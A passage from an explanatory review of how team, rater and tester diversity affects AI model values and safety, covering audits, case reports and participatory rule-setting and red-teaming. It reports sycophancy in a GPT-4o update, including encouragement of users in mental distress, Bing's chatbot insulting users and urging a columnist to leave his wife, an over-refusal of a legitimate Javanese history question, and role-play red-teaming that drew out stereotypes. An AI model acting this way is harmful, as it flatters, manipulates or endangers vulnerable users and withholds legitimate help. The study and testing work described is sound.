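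People in all five countries varied widely, but their average was close to the balanced answers. When 21 leading models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their scores were on the secular and self-expressive side, where only 41 percent of the people's scores fell. The skew was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models became more traditional and security-minded.

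The comparison exaggerates how much people vary. Only about 14 of the 20 requests concerned these two contrasts, so a person's score on each depends on roughly seven choices, and two people with identical tastes could easily get different scores. Chance affects the models' scores less because they answered every request. Still, chance would not put all 21 models on the same side.

This uniformity also limits what raters can teach a model by choosing among its answers. When Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four answers from a model in the usual way, on average only 15 percent of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30 percent contained a security-minded one. A religious rater who sees four secular answers can only choose the best of them. Asking one model to write four answers with diverse values raised these figures to 60 and 53 percent. Bhatia and colleagues had the same problem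 in their training experiments.

### Whose preferences reward models match

Auditors can also test a reward model directly by having it score each possible answer to a survey question. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) did this with seven open reward models. The order in which groups of Americans matched the models' opinions was fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The closest match was with people in the South with less formal education, which is nearly the opposite of what one would expect if reward models reflected the views of highly educated raters.

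However, this may not mean that the models reflect Southerners' views. Yang turned the scores into probabilities, and if a model's scores differ only slightly, its probabilities are nearly equal. Like the coin toss, the model will then seem closest to whichever group is most divided. This could also be why similarity to the whole population varied so much between models, from 0.73 to 0.93 on the PRISM dataset.

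*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often nine reward models preferred the same answer as PRISM's participants. For each trait, it compared the groups with the highest and lowest rates of agreement.

| Trait | Gap between best-matched and worst-matched group, across nine reward models |
|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 points |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 points |
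| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 points |

The gap between the highest and lowest groups tends to be larger for traits with many small groups, such as religion, even if the model treats everyone alike. One model's gap of 10.1 points for religion was not statistically significant, while another's gap of 7.3 points for location was highly significant. The evidence for differences by location is therefore stronger than it looks in the table.

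The study's most useful comparison is between two reward models built on the same base model, Mistral 7B, with different preference data. One had gaps of 14.9 points for religion and 8.1 for location, and the other had gaps of 9.9 and 5.1. Since both share a base model, the preference data might explain the difference, but two datasets can differ in their prompts, answers and instructions as well as their raters.

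In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) tested four small chat models on rating offensive and hateful posts. They built a profile of each model from the posts where its rating matched no human rater's, then identified the quarter of human raters whose profiles were most similar. If groups did not differ, 25 percent of each would be in that quarter. In most of the tests, it included about 22 percent of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and 29 percent of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania.

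Lai and colleagues suspect that the cause is pretraining, because models from Meta and Alibaba gave nearly the same result. They also note that young African men were the largest of the ten groups, with 169 raters, and conclude that recruiting more people from a group may not help. But these raters contributed to the dataset used for the audit, not to the models' training, so the size of the group isn't evidence of what recruitment would achieve. The gap is also small. In a group of 169 people, chance alone would typically move the figure by about 3 points in either direction, and one of the ten groups has to come last. When the researchers profiled the models on the same posts that these raters had judged, one Llama model was closer than average to the young African men.

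### Safety outside English

Differences in safety between languages can be much larger than these differences in opinion. In *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) describe how models are less useful and more likely to produce harmful content in languages with little digital text, such as Hausa, Igbo and Javanese.

Their main figures come from a 2024 study of GPT-4. The model produced harmful content in response to about 1 percent of harmful requests in English and about 35 percent in the less-resourced languages. It followed ordinary instructions almost perfectly in English but only about 80 percent of the time in the other languages. It also refused to answer a legitimate question in Javanese about the 1965–66 mass killings in Indonesia, though it answered the same question in English. These results are old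 for this field and do not measure the gap in the best models of 2026.

Published research is poorly suited to measuring that gap. Lucas and colleagues reviewed 207 studies of language model safety and found that 189, or 91 percent, were entirely or mainly about English. Only 18 seriously tested a less-resourced language. The review covered only papers written in English, so it may have missed work on other languages.

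Reward models seem to be part of the cause. Lucas and colleagues report that in less-resourced languages these models choose the better of two answers only 49 to 50 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing, so training on their scores gives a model almost no guidance. They trace the problem to pretraining, where a model sees too little text in these languages, and cite reductions of 78 to 89 percent in harmful output when developers teach safety at that stage. If they are right, hiring a few hundred Igbo-speaking raters late in development would help less than hiring them to shape the data from the start.

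### Harms missing from the tests

A model can also pass every safety test because no test covers the harm it causes. Lucas and colleagues make this argument, drawing on African researchers such as Shakir Mohamed, a South African computer scientist who has written about colonial patterns in AI. Safety tests mostly use categories of harm from Western law and corporate policy. Caste slurs in South Asia, ethnic targeting in East Africa and sectarian incitement in the Middle East may fit these categories badly, and systems trained in English often fail to recognise these harms.

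An English test translated into Swahili still misses any harms that the English version left out. The translation may even hide this gap, since the company can now report that it tested the model in Swahili. Adding testers who follow the same list won't help either. The people who choose what to test therefore matter more here than the people who run the tests.

Nearly every test arguably already includes a broad category, such as "hatred towards an ethnic group", that covers insults in Kenya as well as in the United States. If so, the problem is that testers and automated filters don't recognise the local words, which speakers of the language could fix without rewriting the list of harms. A harm with no Western counterpart would need a new category. The review doesn't measure how common each situation is.

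### Telling the causes apart

If American raters, English web text and an American company's policies would each make a model's answers resemble American opinion, the resemblance alone doesn't show which of them caused it. To find out, researchers have to change one cause at a time.

| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Who judges the answers | Base model, answers shown, instructions and training method |
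| Web text | The pretraining data | All later training |
| Written rules | The specification or the raters' instructions | Base model and raters |
| Deliberate policy | Whether the company has a position on the topic | The model, and how divided the public is on the topic |
| Market priorities | The country the product is for | The company and the base model |

Existing studies cover parts of this table. Ali and colleagues changed the raters, and Christian and colleagues changed the base model, but neither experiment shows how the causes interact. A developer could find out by training eight models, one for each combination of two base models, two pools of raters and two sets of instructions. If, for example, changing the raters made a large difference under loose instructions but almost none under strict ones, the developer would know that a broader pool is worth paying for only if the instructions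 leave raters some freedom to disagree.

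## Case reports of failures that teams missed

An audit looks at thousands of answers at once. A case report starts from one failure and works backwards to ask why nobody stopped it, and the usual answer is that the team lacked the right people. Such a report can show how a narrow team might miss a fault. It is much weaker evidence that the team's make-up caused the miss, because nobody knows what a different team would have done with the same product. Four questions help to judge each case:

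1. Was the affected group, or the affected use, missing from testing?
2. Would a member of that group have noticed the fault?
3. Had anyone already warned about it?
4. What else could explain the failure?

The link to team make-up is strong if the group was missing from the team, a member would almost certainly have noticed the fault, and the group's absence best explains why it got through. The link is weak if something other than the team explains most of the failure, or if the company went ahead despite a warning and members of the group would often have missed the fault too. The link is partial in all other cases.

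### Designers who take themselves as the typical user

The sociologist Madeleine Akrich studied how designers picture their users, either explicitly, through surveys and user tests, or implicitly. *User Representations* (Akrich, 1995) is the usual source for "I-methodology", in which designers assume, often without realising it, that users will share their own tastes and skills. *Gendered User-Representations* (Rommes, 2000) cites Akrich's finding that implicit methods tend to influence a design more than explicit ones, contrary to what designers expect.

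*Gender in the Design of the Digital City of Amsterdam* (Rommes, van Oost and Oudshoorn, 1999) traced the habit through an early online community. The Digital City opened in January 1994 to give people free e-mail, access to the Internet and a place to discuss local politics. Its founders wanted everyone to take part, and put a public terminal in an old people's home. Three months after the opening, only 9 percent of users were women.

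The man who wrote the manual told the researchers that he had learned the system himself and then written down what he learned. The main programmer combined about six software packages, so the same key did different things in different parts of the system. He expected people to enjoy learning it by trial and error because he had enjoyed it himself.

A shortage of women cannot be the whole explanation, since a woman, Marleen Stikker, founded and led the project, and the planning group had four women and about fifteen men. Rommes and colleagues found that having women in these roles did not lead the project to pay more attention to women as users. Designers of both sexes were fascinated by new technology, unlike most people in Amsterdam.

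Men also owned most of the computers in the Netherlands, so any online service in 1994 would probably have attracted more men. According to a survey that Rommes cites, women who used the Digital City found it easier to use, on the whole, than men did. This doesn't rule out a problem with the design, because women who gave up in the first week would not have answered the survey. But the team's make-up explains at most part of why fewer women used the service.

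The redesign later that year shows how hard it can be to correct the problem by involving users. The organisers refused to give existing users a formal say, partly because those users were so unrepresentative, but did not consult anyone else. In practice, users could influence the new version only if they programmed it themselves. Four users, all male hackers, joined the design team, and the new version required a colour monitor and a fast modem.

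*Configuring the User as Everybody* (Oudshoorn, Rommes and Stienstra, 2004) compares the Digital City with New Topia, a commercial service that ran through a television and a telephone line. Both were meant for everybody. New Topia's designers were mostly men and did little testing before launch. The service appealed mainly to young single men without computers, even though the company had a financial reason to reach everyone else.

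### Upside-down videos

Bock and Welle (2014), in *You don’t know what you don’t know*, report that when Google launched a YouTube iPhone app for uploading videos, between 5 and 10 percent of the videos arrived upside down. People usually turn a phone the other way when they hold it in their left hand, and the developers, who were "almost exclusively right-handed", had not allowed for this.

A left-handed developer would have noticed the fault when they played back their first video. Almost any group of ordinary users would have noticed it too. If 5 to 10 percent of uploads are upside down, 30 uploads by randomly chosen people have a 79 to 96 percent chance of including at least one upside-down video.

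The team was not necessarily unusual, though. About nine people in ten are right-handed, so a team of ten picked at random has a 35 percent chance of including no left-hander. Even a representative team of ten would have only one, who might have been working on something else. A checklist that included holding the phone both ways would have been more reliable, and a right-handed tester could have followed it.

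The evidence for this story is one paragraph in a blog post by two Google managers promoting the company's workshop on unconscious bias. An earlier notice, Search Engine Roundtable's *YouTube Capture* (2013), quotes a YouTube employee describing a "temporary issue" in version 1.4 of the company's Capture app that turned videos upside down if the record button was on the left during filming. If this was the same fault, it may have been a mistake in one version of the app rather than an assumption in the original design.

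A programming slip explains why the fault existed but not why nobody caught it before release. A left-handed tester probably would have caught it, so if Google's account of the team is accurate, the oversight is strongly linked to the team's make-up.

### A health app without periods

In June 2014, Apple announced an iPhone app that promised users their "whole health picture". Lewis pointed out in *Apple's Health App Tracks Almost Everything, Except Periods* that people could record their blood alcohol level and their daily intake of molybdenum, a trace mineral, but not their menstrual cycle.

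Women immediately noticed that the app didn't track periods. The Mary Sue published *Apple’s New Health App Tracks Everything But Your Period* the week Apple announced the app. Other apps already tracked periods, but Apple still released its app without the feature. Larson complained in *Why won’t Apple add period-tracking to its Health app?* that it was still missing after the iOS 8.2 update, and Apple added it only with iOS 9 in 2015. A failure to notice the omission can therefore explain Apple's original plan, but hardly the 15 months that followed.

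The popular explanation, that Apple's staff were mostly men, began as a guess by a journalist at The Verge, a technology site. About 30 percent of Apple's employees were women, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple iOS 9 HealthKit will track duration and intensity of menstrual cycles*, so thousands of women at the company could have spotted the omission, but far fewer had the power to act on it. Larson notes that only one of Apple's top executives was a woman.

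The built-in health apps from Google and Samsung still lacked period tracking when Apple added it. The whole industry may have shared a blind spot, or all three companies may have thought specialist apps already met the need. Fear of regulation is a less convincing explanation. MobiHealthNews' *In-Depth* reports that in June 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration added apps that log data such as weight and blood pressure to a list of those it might choose not to regulate as medical devices.

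Heer (2014), in *HealthKit Should Allow Tracking of Menstrual Cycle Data*, recalls assuming that the app had hidden the option to track menstrual cycles because he is a man. A male tester could easily have made the same assumption and reported nothing, which is a small point in favor of having women test the app.

The link is partial and has more to do with who set the priorities than with who tested the app. Apple's guide, *Track your period with Cycle Tracking*, now also covers pregnancy and menopause.

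### Faces the test sets left out

Unlike an upside-down video or a missing feature, a program's higher error rate for some groups of people takes statistics to detect. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. Two existing test sets were 80 and 86 percent light-skinned, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden.

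| Share of faces misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

A company that relied on the older test sets would have had trouble seeing this. In one of them, a US government set called IJB-A, only 4.4 percent of the people were darker-skinned women. With that mix of faces and the error rates in the table, IBM's program would have been wrong about 5 percent of the time overall, which might have seemed good enough to sell.

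If five darker-skinned women on the team had each tried one photograph, the chance of at least one wrong answer would have been 69 percent with Microsoft's program and 88 percent with IBM's. They might have noticed the error, but a single wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake. Finding the pattern required a test set sorted by both sex and skin type, which people of any background could have assembled.

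Buolamwini and Gebru cite two earlier warnings. Research from 2012 found that face recognition worked less well for women, Black people and young adults, and a 2015 US government report found that programs like these made more errors on women's faces. Neither measured how these products performed on combinations of sex and skin type.

The most likely cause is the training data, although none of the companies said what data it used. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) points out that widely used collections consist of celebrities and contain too many light-skinned people. The gap also appeared within the South African photographs, which were of consistent quality, so poor photographs do not explain it.

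Nobody has published the make-up of the three teams. The engineers behind Face++, which comes from a company based in China, presumably had little in common demographically with IBM's, yet both companies' programs did worst on the same group. This makes the evidence for a link to team make-up weak, though the evidence that the test sets were unrepresentative is very good. A more varied team might have questioned those test sets sooner, but that is speculation.

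The companies' response also suggests that they could fix the fault without changing their teams much. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes a follow-up study by Raji and Buolamwini, which found that the companies had updated their programs and greatly reduced the gaps. All three did so within about seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon's program, which was not in the first audit, misclassified 31 percent of these women. *Saving Face* (2020) found notably larger gaps for Clarifai, which nobody had publicly audited for this task, than for Microsoft and Amazon, which had both been publicly audited by then.

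However, the companies' later scores may overstate accuracy. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) warns that the companies might have trained their programs on the parliamentary photographs before the later tests. The researchers trained their own program without those photographs, and its errors followed much the same pattern as in 2018.

### The flattering update

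More representative testers might well have done better in all of these cases, but in April 2025 a group of testers that was close to representative approved a faulty product at OpenAI.

OpenAI says the update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse.

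Standard test results were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not call it sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and the company's own specification for the model included an instruction not to flatter people.

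OpenAI weighed the good results against the experts' unease and released the update because the trial users liked it. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, staff could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday, they began to restore the old version.

This is some evidence against the idea that more representative testers catch more faults. The users in the A/B test were almost certainly more like the public than OpenAI's model designers were, and adding more of them would have made the mistake more likely. If 55 percent of users prefer the flattering version, a majority will prefer it in about 82 percent of trials with 100 users and in more than 99.9 percent of trials with 1,000.

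Many of the trial users probably saw the flattery without recognising it as a fault, since someone who is told their risky business plan is brilliant has little reason to complain. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. If he is right, OpenAI could have learned more from the same kinds of people by having them judge one another's conversations.

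The case also does not show that OpenAI should always trust its experts. The company does not say how many of them had doubts, or how often they have doubted updates that turned out well. Lambert writes that slightly strange models are common in AI development. If testers feel uneasy about half of all updates, their unease about any one of them is weak evidence of a problem.

The best argument for a link to team make-up is OpenAI's admission that it had not focused on people who use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Lambert suggests that many people at the leading companies use elaborate prompts or special versions of a model, and so lose touch with what the average user sees. This would be a form of I-methodology, and it fits the surveys of what staff and the public do with these models. Lambert offers no data, however. The A/B test presumably did include people who wanted personal advice,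 but OpenAI had no way to tell whether the advice was good for them.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) offers other explanations: the commercial incentive to please users, the departure of many safety researchers over the previous year, and, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI's sharp cuts to the time and resources for safety testing. The brief does not show that the researchers who left, or longer testing, would have caught this problem.

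The link to team make-up is weak, because insiders noticed something and many affected users did not. OpenAI's remedies fit this reading. It said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results look good, none of which requires different testers. It also proposed an early trial for volunteers, but they are likely to be enthusiasts.

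### Long conversations with Bing

Microsoft opened a preview of its Bing chatbot in February 2023, expecting people to use it mainly to search the web. Some talked to it for hours instead. Within days, ordinary users had found that it argued with people and insulted some of them. It also told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse its Bing chatbot or provoke it into a tone the company had not intended. The company also said it had not fully envisioned people using the chatbot for social entertainment. It soon limited each conversation to five turns, then gradually relaxed the limit.

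In this case, an important use does seem to have received too little testing, and anyone who tried it would have noticed the result. A user of an earlier trial had even complained on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022 that the chatbot was rude. Microsoft was also hurrying to release the chatbot before Google had a competing product.

The failure is partly linked to team make-up, because engineers who think of a chatbot as a search tool may not think of confiding in it. But the length of the test conversations mattered more than the testers' backgrounds. Microsoft's engineers could probably have found the fault if somebody had told them to chat with the bot about their feelings for two hours.

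### Users in mental distress

A long conversation is much riskier for someone who is losing touch with reality. Georgetown Law collects reports from 2025 of chatbots that encouraged such people. When a user wrote during the GPT-4o episode that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them. In other reported cases, ChatGPT told a man that he could fly if he believed it strongly enough, and played a romantic partner to a man with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. The second man later died after charging at police with a knife.

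These reports show that the model can respond dangerously to people in distress, but they cannot show how often it does so. They also cannot show how much it worsens people's condition, because some of these people would have become seriously ill even without a chatbot. The brief also covers sycophancy in general, so the reports don't all concern the April update.

A developer cannot easily solve this by including the people affected among its testers. If one user in 1,000 were in such a state, a group of 500 randomly chosen testers would have only a 39 percent chance of including one, while a service with 500 million weekly users would have half a million of them. Recruiting them deliberately would raise an ethical problem, because the test might cause the harm it was meant to detect.

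Affected users may also fail to recognize a bad answer. A person who believes they are a messenger from God may think an answer that agrees with them is the best they have ever had. Even if an A/B test fully represented such users, they would push the result in the wrong direction.

People who have recovered, relatives and clinicians may be better judges. They could read conversations afterwards or play someone in crisis, but expertise doesn't guarantee success, as the psychologists who advised on a therapy chatbot in China found. OpenAI was already testing how its models answered questions about suicide and health. Those tests should help someone who asks openly for help, but a person with delusions may ask about something else, and the danger may build up over hundreds of messages.

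Designers also overlooked people in distress before chatbots. In 2014, a post on the sociology site The Society Pages pointed out that iPhone users could not delete Apple's Health app, so people with eating disorders were constantly tempted to log numbers. The post suggested that Apple's designers probably hadn't thought about these people at all.

Team make-up only weakly explains failures like these. A staff that mirrored the public exactly might include many people who had once been seriously ill, whose experience would be useful, but it would rarely include anyone who was in crisis while testing a model at work.

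### Which cases people remember

| Case | Missing from testing? | Would a member have noticed? | Earlier warning? | Main rival explanation | Link to team make-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital City | Newcomers to computers, mostly | Probably | None known | Men owned most computers | Partial |
| YouTube uploads | Left-handers, apparently | Yes | None known | Slip in one version | Strong |
| Apple Health | Women, perhaps, among those deciding | Yes | Yes | Other priorities | Partial |
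| *Gender Shades* | Darker-skinned women, in test sets | A single error, perhaps | Yes, in part | Training data | Weak |
| GPT-4o update | Personal advice, in dedicated tests | Often not | Yes, but vague | Reward from user ratings | Weak |
| Bing chat | Long social conversations | Yes | One complaint | Hurry to release | Partial |

Team make-up was strongly to blame in one of these six cases, but that share can't be generalised to other failures because the cases weren't picked at random. People retell them because they illustrate a point. Google's managers, for example, told the YouTube story to explain why their staff needed training. If the app had crashed for left-handed and right-handed people alike, people would have treated it as an ordinary bug and not asked about the developers' handedness.

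We also learn little from the make-up of the teams in the best-known cases without comparing them with other teams. Suppose an industry has 90 uniform teams and 10 mixed ones, and each team releases one product with a serious fault. Uniform teams would then account for 90% of the failures, even though a team's make-up had no effect.

Case reports are also biased in the other direction, because when a tester catches a fault before release, the evidence is usually a line in a private bug list. We know about the deaf colleague who made a team in Brazil and Portugal rethink its product only because researchers asked. Varied teams may have prevented many failures that would have become famous, and uniform teams with good checklists may have done so too.

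Mixed teams miss things too, but people seldom describe those failures as being about diversity. The Digital City had a woman in charge and still attracted few women. Its designers had similar enthusiasms, so they could overlook the same problems, much as the engineers in the experiment with maths scores tended to make the same errors. Counting the team's members by sex would have made it look better prepared for women users than it was.

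A company could get a less biased picture from its own records by listing every serious fault from a given period, including those testers caught before release, and noting who reported each one first and who had tried the same feature without noticing a problem. With enough entries, it could estimate how much each kind of tester adds, instead of guessing from the failures that reached the newspapers.

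## Trials of wider participation in setting rules and testing

A few developers and researchers have involved a wider range of people directly, rather than guessing from past failures what those people would have done. Some asked members of the public to write or judge a model's rules, and others asked people affected by a stereotype to test a model for it.

### From asking users to sharing decisions

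The idea behind these trials comes from Scandinavian factories and printing works. In the early 1970s, the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union and the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard studied the computer systems that employers were introducing. Union members learned how the systems worked and drew up their own demands, and the project led to agreements that gave workers a say over new technology. Researchers and unions in Sweden and Denmark set up similar projects. In the best known, UTOPIA (1981–1985), typographers and researchers designed tools for laying out newspaper pages. Using simple mock-ups, some of them cardboard, typographers could act out their work on a machine that did not exist yet and object if its design made the work harder.

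This tradition became known as participatory design. Payroll clerks, for example, help decide what a new program does, and perhaps whether their employer should buy it at all. In user research, by contrast, a company might ask the clerks which of two screens they find clearer, but it makes the decisions itself. The Scandinavian workers could insist on participating because unions backed them. People who answer an online survey about a chatbot have no such leverage, so their influence depends largely on what the company has promised to do with their answers.

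### A constitution from the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, had members of the public write principles and then trained a model on them. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the process:

1. They recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region.
2. Each person voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 30 statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could then add their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
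3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and demands that training could not meet, such as reporting crimes. This left 275 statements.
4. They took the statements with the broadest support, merged similar ones and reworded each in the format of Anthropic's own principles.
5. They trained one model on this public constitution and another on the constitution that Anthropic was using for Claude.

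The researchers influenced the outcome at several points. They wrote 21 statements to start the voting, seven of them based directly on Anthropic's principles. They also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it. In March 2023, only 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the screening may have excluded a large part of the public. The researchers did not balance the sample by race because the survey company's tools did not allow it.

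The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. Its principles tended to describe good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's more often described behaviour to avoid.

The two models had the same pretraining data, human feedback and settings, so the experiment isolates the effect of the written rules unusually well. They scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The BBQ test checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias than the standard model in all nine BBQ categories, including disability. When someone asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused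 to answer.

Human raters scored the models similarly, with no significant difference in helpfulness. The other score differed by 22 points, which corresponds to one model winning about 53 percent of comparisons. The paper calls this score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better on it.

On survey questions about politics, the public's model matched the opinions of every political group 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the standard model did. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model more often declined to give an opinion. Rules chosen by a nearly representative sample therefore made the model's answers less representative of public opinion. Someone can hold firm views on immigration and still want a chatbot to stay out of the argument, so similarity to public opinion, which most audits measure, is a poor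 guide to whether the public would approve of a model.

The researchers trained only one model on each constitution and had no direct measure of how well either model followed its rules. A second public constitution, from another thousand people, would have shown how much of the difference came from who happened to take part.

### Guarding against majority rule

A simple vote would let a large group impose rules that a smaller one rejects. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues used software to sort participants into groups with similar voting patterns and found two. They then scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it:

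group-aware consensus = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

Suppose group A has 80 percent of the participants. If 98 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B agree with a statement, its overall support is 86 percent but its score is 0.39. A statement that 86 percent of each group supports has almost the same overall support but a score of 0.74. The cut-off in the experiment was about 0.72, so only the second statement would have passed. No statement could pass unless at least 72 percent of each group agreed with it.

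This protects the groups that the software finds, but not a small minority scattered across both. For example, if a rule made a chatbot harder for blind people to use, and blind people were 2 percent of each group, the rule would score 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.96 even if all of them rejected it and everyone else accepted it. That is as high as any statement scored in the experiment. The public constitution did include a principle about disability, but it qualified because most other people supported it too.

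The method also avoids the most divisive questions. If the two groups disagree about how a chatbot should discuss abortion, no rule on the subject will pass, and the chatbot's behavior will depend on the company's choices or on what the model learned elsewhere. The researchers likewise did not specify what the model should do when two principles conflicted.

According to its 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. It did not replace the constitution with the public's.

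### What OpenAI changed and what it declined

For a 2025 study of public views on its Model Spec, the written rules for its models, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each person looked at 5 to 20 requests on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices.

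A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time, and most of the larger disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure may overstate how closely the written rules match participants' views. As OpenAI acknowledges, the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, so it may have filled gaps in the rules with what people tend to like.

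To turn the disagreements into proposals, OpenAI tried two methods. In one, a model looked for patterns, proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. The proposals then went through the company's internal review, with these results among others:

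| Subject | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Reworded the rule to make clear that it allows such content on any topic, including a particular politician or party |
| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Declined, although many participants wanted more of it |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Postponed, although a large share of participants supported it |

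OpenAI refused the tailored political content because someone could use it to target individual voters on a large scale. Participants judged one conversation at a time, so they could hardly have considered that ten million different persuasive letters might swing an election, even though a single letter looks harmless. Participants agreed with the company's existing plans on erotica, but the company said it needed better safeguards first.

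These reasons are sensible, but the participants never heard them. OpenAI could have gone back to the same people, explained the danger of mass targeting and asked whether they still wanted the change. It also did not check the final proposals with them. By the Scandinavian standard, this was user research, although OpenAI published the data and some of the requests it turned down, which is more than companies usually disclose.

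### Letting the public write the marking scheme

OpenAI's researchers returned to this material in January 2026. A ranking shows which answer someone prefers but not why, so *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used criteria that about 1,000 participants had rated or written for each request. They rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). For example, for a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, participants wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 requests and around 15,000 criteria.

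The full version keeps criteria that contradict one another, while a shorter version keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria per request. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary, while another wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context. The short version includes neither criterion. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

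The full version gives individuals more weight. A criterion's influence is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated 6 on average counts for 6 × 2 = 12, while one that a single person wrote and rated 10 counts for 10. This preserves unusual concerns. But participants never saw the criteria that others wrote, so nobody knows whether they would have agreed, objected or not cared.

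In a follow-up with 982 people, individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on these criteria in a little over 60 percent of comparisons. The scores matched the order preferred by the group as a whole about 75 percent of the time. Results were similar for people who had written the criteria and for newcomers. As in the labelling studies, a group's average was easier to predict than one person's choice.

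Criteria like these could make a reward model's standards visible, so a critic could object to a specific criterion instead of an unexplained score. So far, Hitzig and colleagues have presented them for studying disagreement and comparing models, and have not reported training a model on them.

### Testing a stereotype about oneself

The public can also help look for faults. South Koreans use the derogatory term *jibangdae* for universities outside the Seoul area, and often assume that people who went to them are less able. In a 2026 study, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, researchers asked 20 students and graduates of these universities to provoke chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, into repeating the stereotype. Participants received a short lesson and some sample tactics, then spent 45 minutes attacking a chatbot of their choice. They earned $38 for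 a session of two to two and a half hours.

Participants based their tests on their own experience. One private tutor had heard that parents in a competitive district wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. He asked ChatGPT to play such a parent, gossiping with a friend after interviewing a graduate of a *jibangdae* (regional university). ChatGPT added insults about the graduate's appearance and confidence that the tutor had not suggested. Others imagined job interviews, family meals and blind dates. Many pressed harder when an answer made them uncomfortable by reminding them of something that had happened to them.

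Participants judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful. They also objected to answers that contained no insult but presented discrimination as a fact of life that individuals should overcome by working harder. A company's list of forbidden content might easily omit such answers. Some participants found them hard to judge, because a statement about how employers behave can be both hurtful and true.

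The work took a toll on them.

| Measure | Change after the session | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Esteem for their own group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | |

(Sizes are in standard deviations of the participants' individual changes.)

Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend further support. One participant said that when the AI spoke, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me", because its data came from society at large. The fall in group esteem was barely statistically significant, but the rise in distress is hard to attribute to chance.

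Yet 14 participants wanted more time, and most were willing to take part again. They said they felt proud when an attack succeeded and had a sense of agency because they could now find faults in AI and warn others about them. Some planned to follow AI legislation or to question chatbots' answers more.

The study had no comparison group, which limits what it can establish about the benefits or the harm. Participants believed outsiders could not have asked such searching questions, but the study included no outsiders, and in *STAR* attackers from the targeted group had no clear advantage. The distress might have come from participants attacking their own group or from reading abuse for 45 minutes. Researchers could separate these causes by randomly assigning some participants to a stereotype about another group, and by giving outsiders the *jibangdae* task.

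The researchers suggest also counting a chatbot's good answers as achievements, so that participants don't succeed only when the chatbot insults them. They also recommend teaching participants beforehand how models come to produce prejudice. Another option would be to have insiders write the scenarios and software carry out the attacks.

### Invented testers

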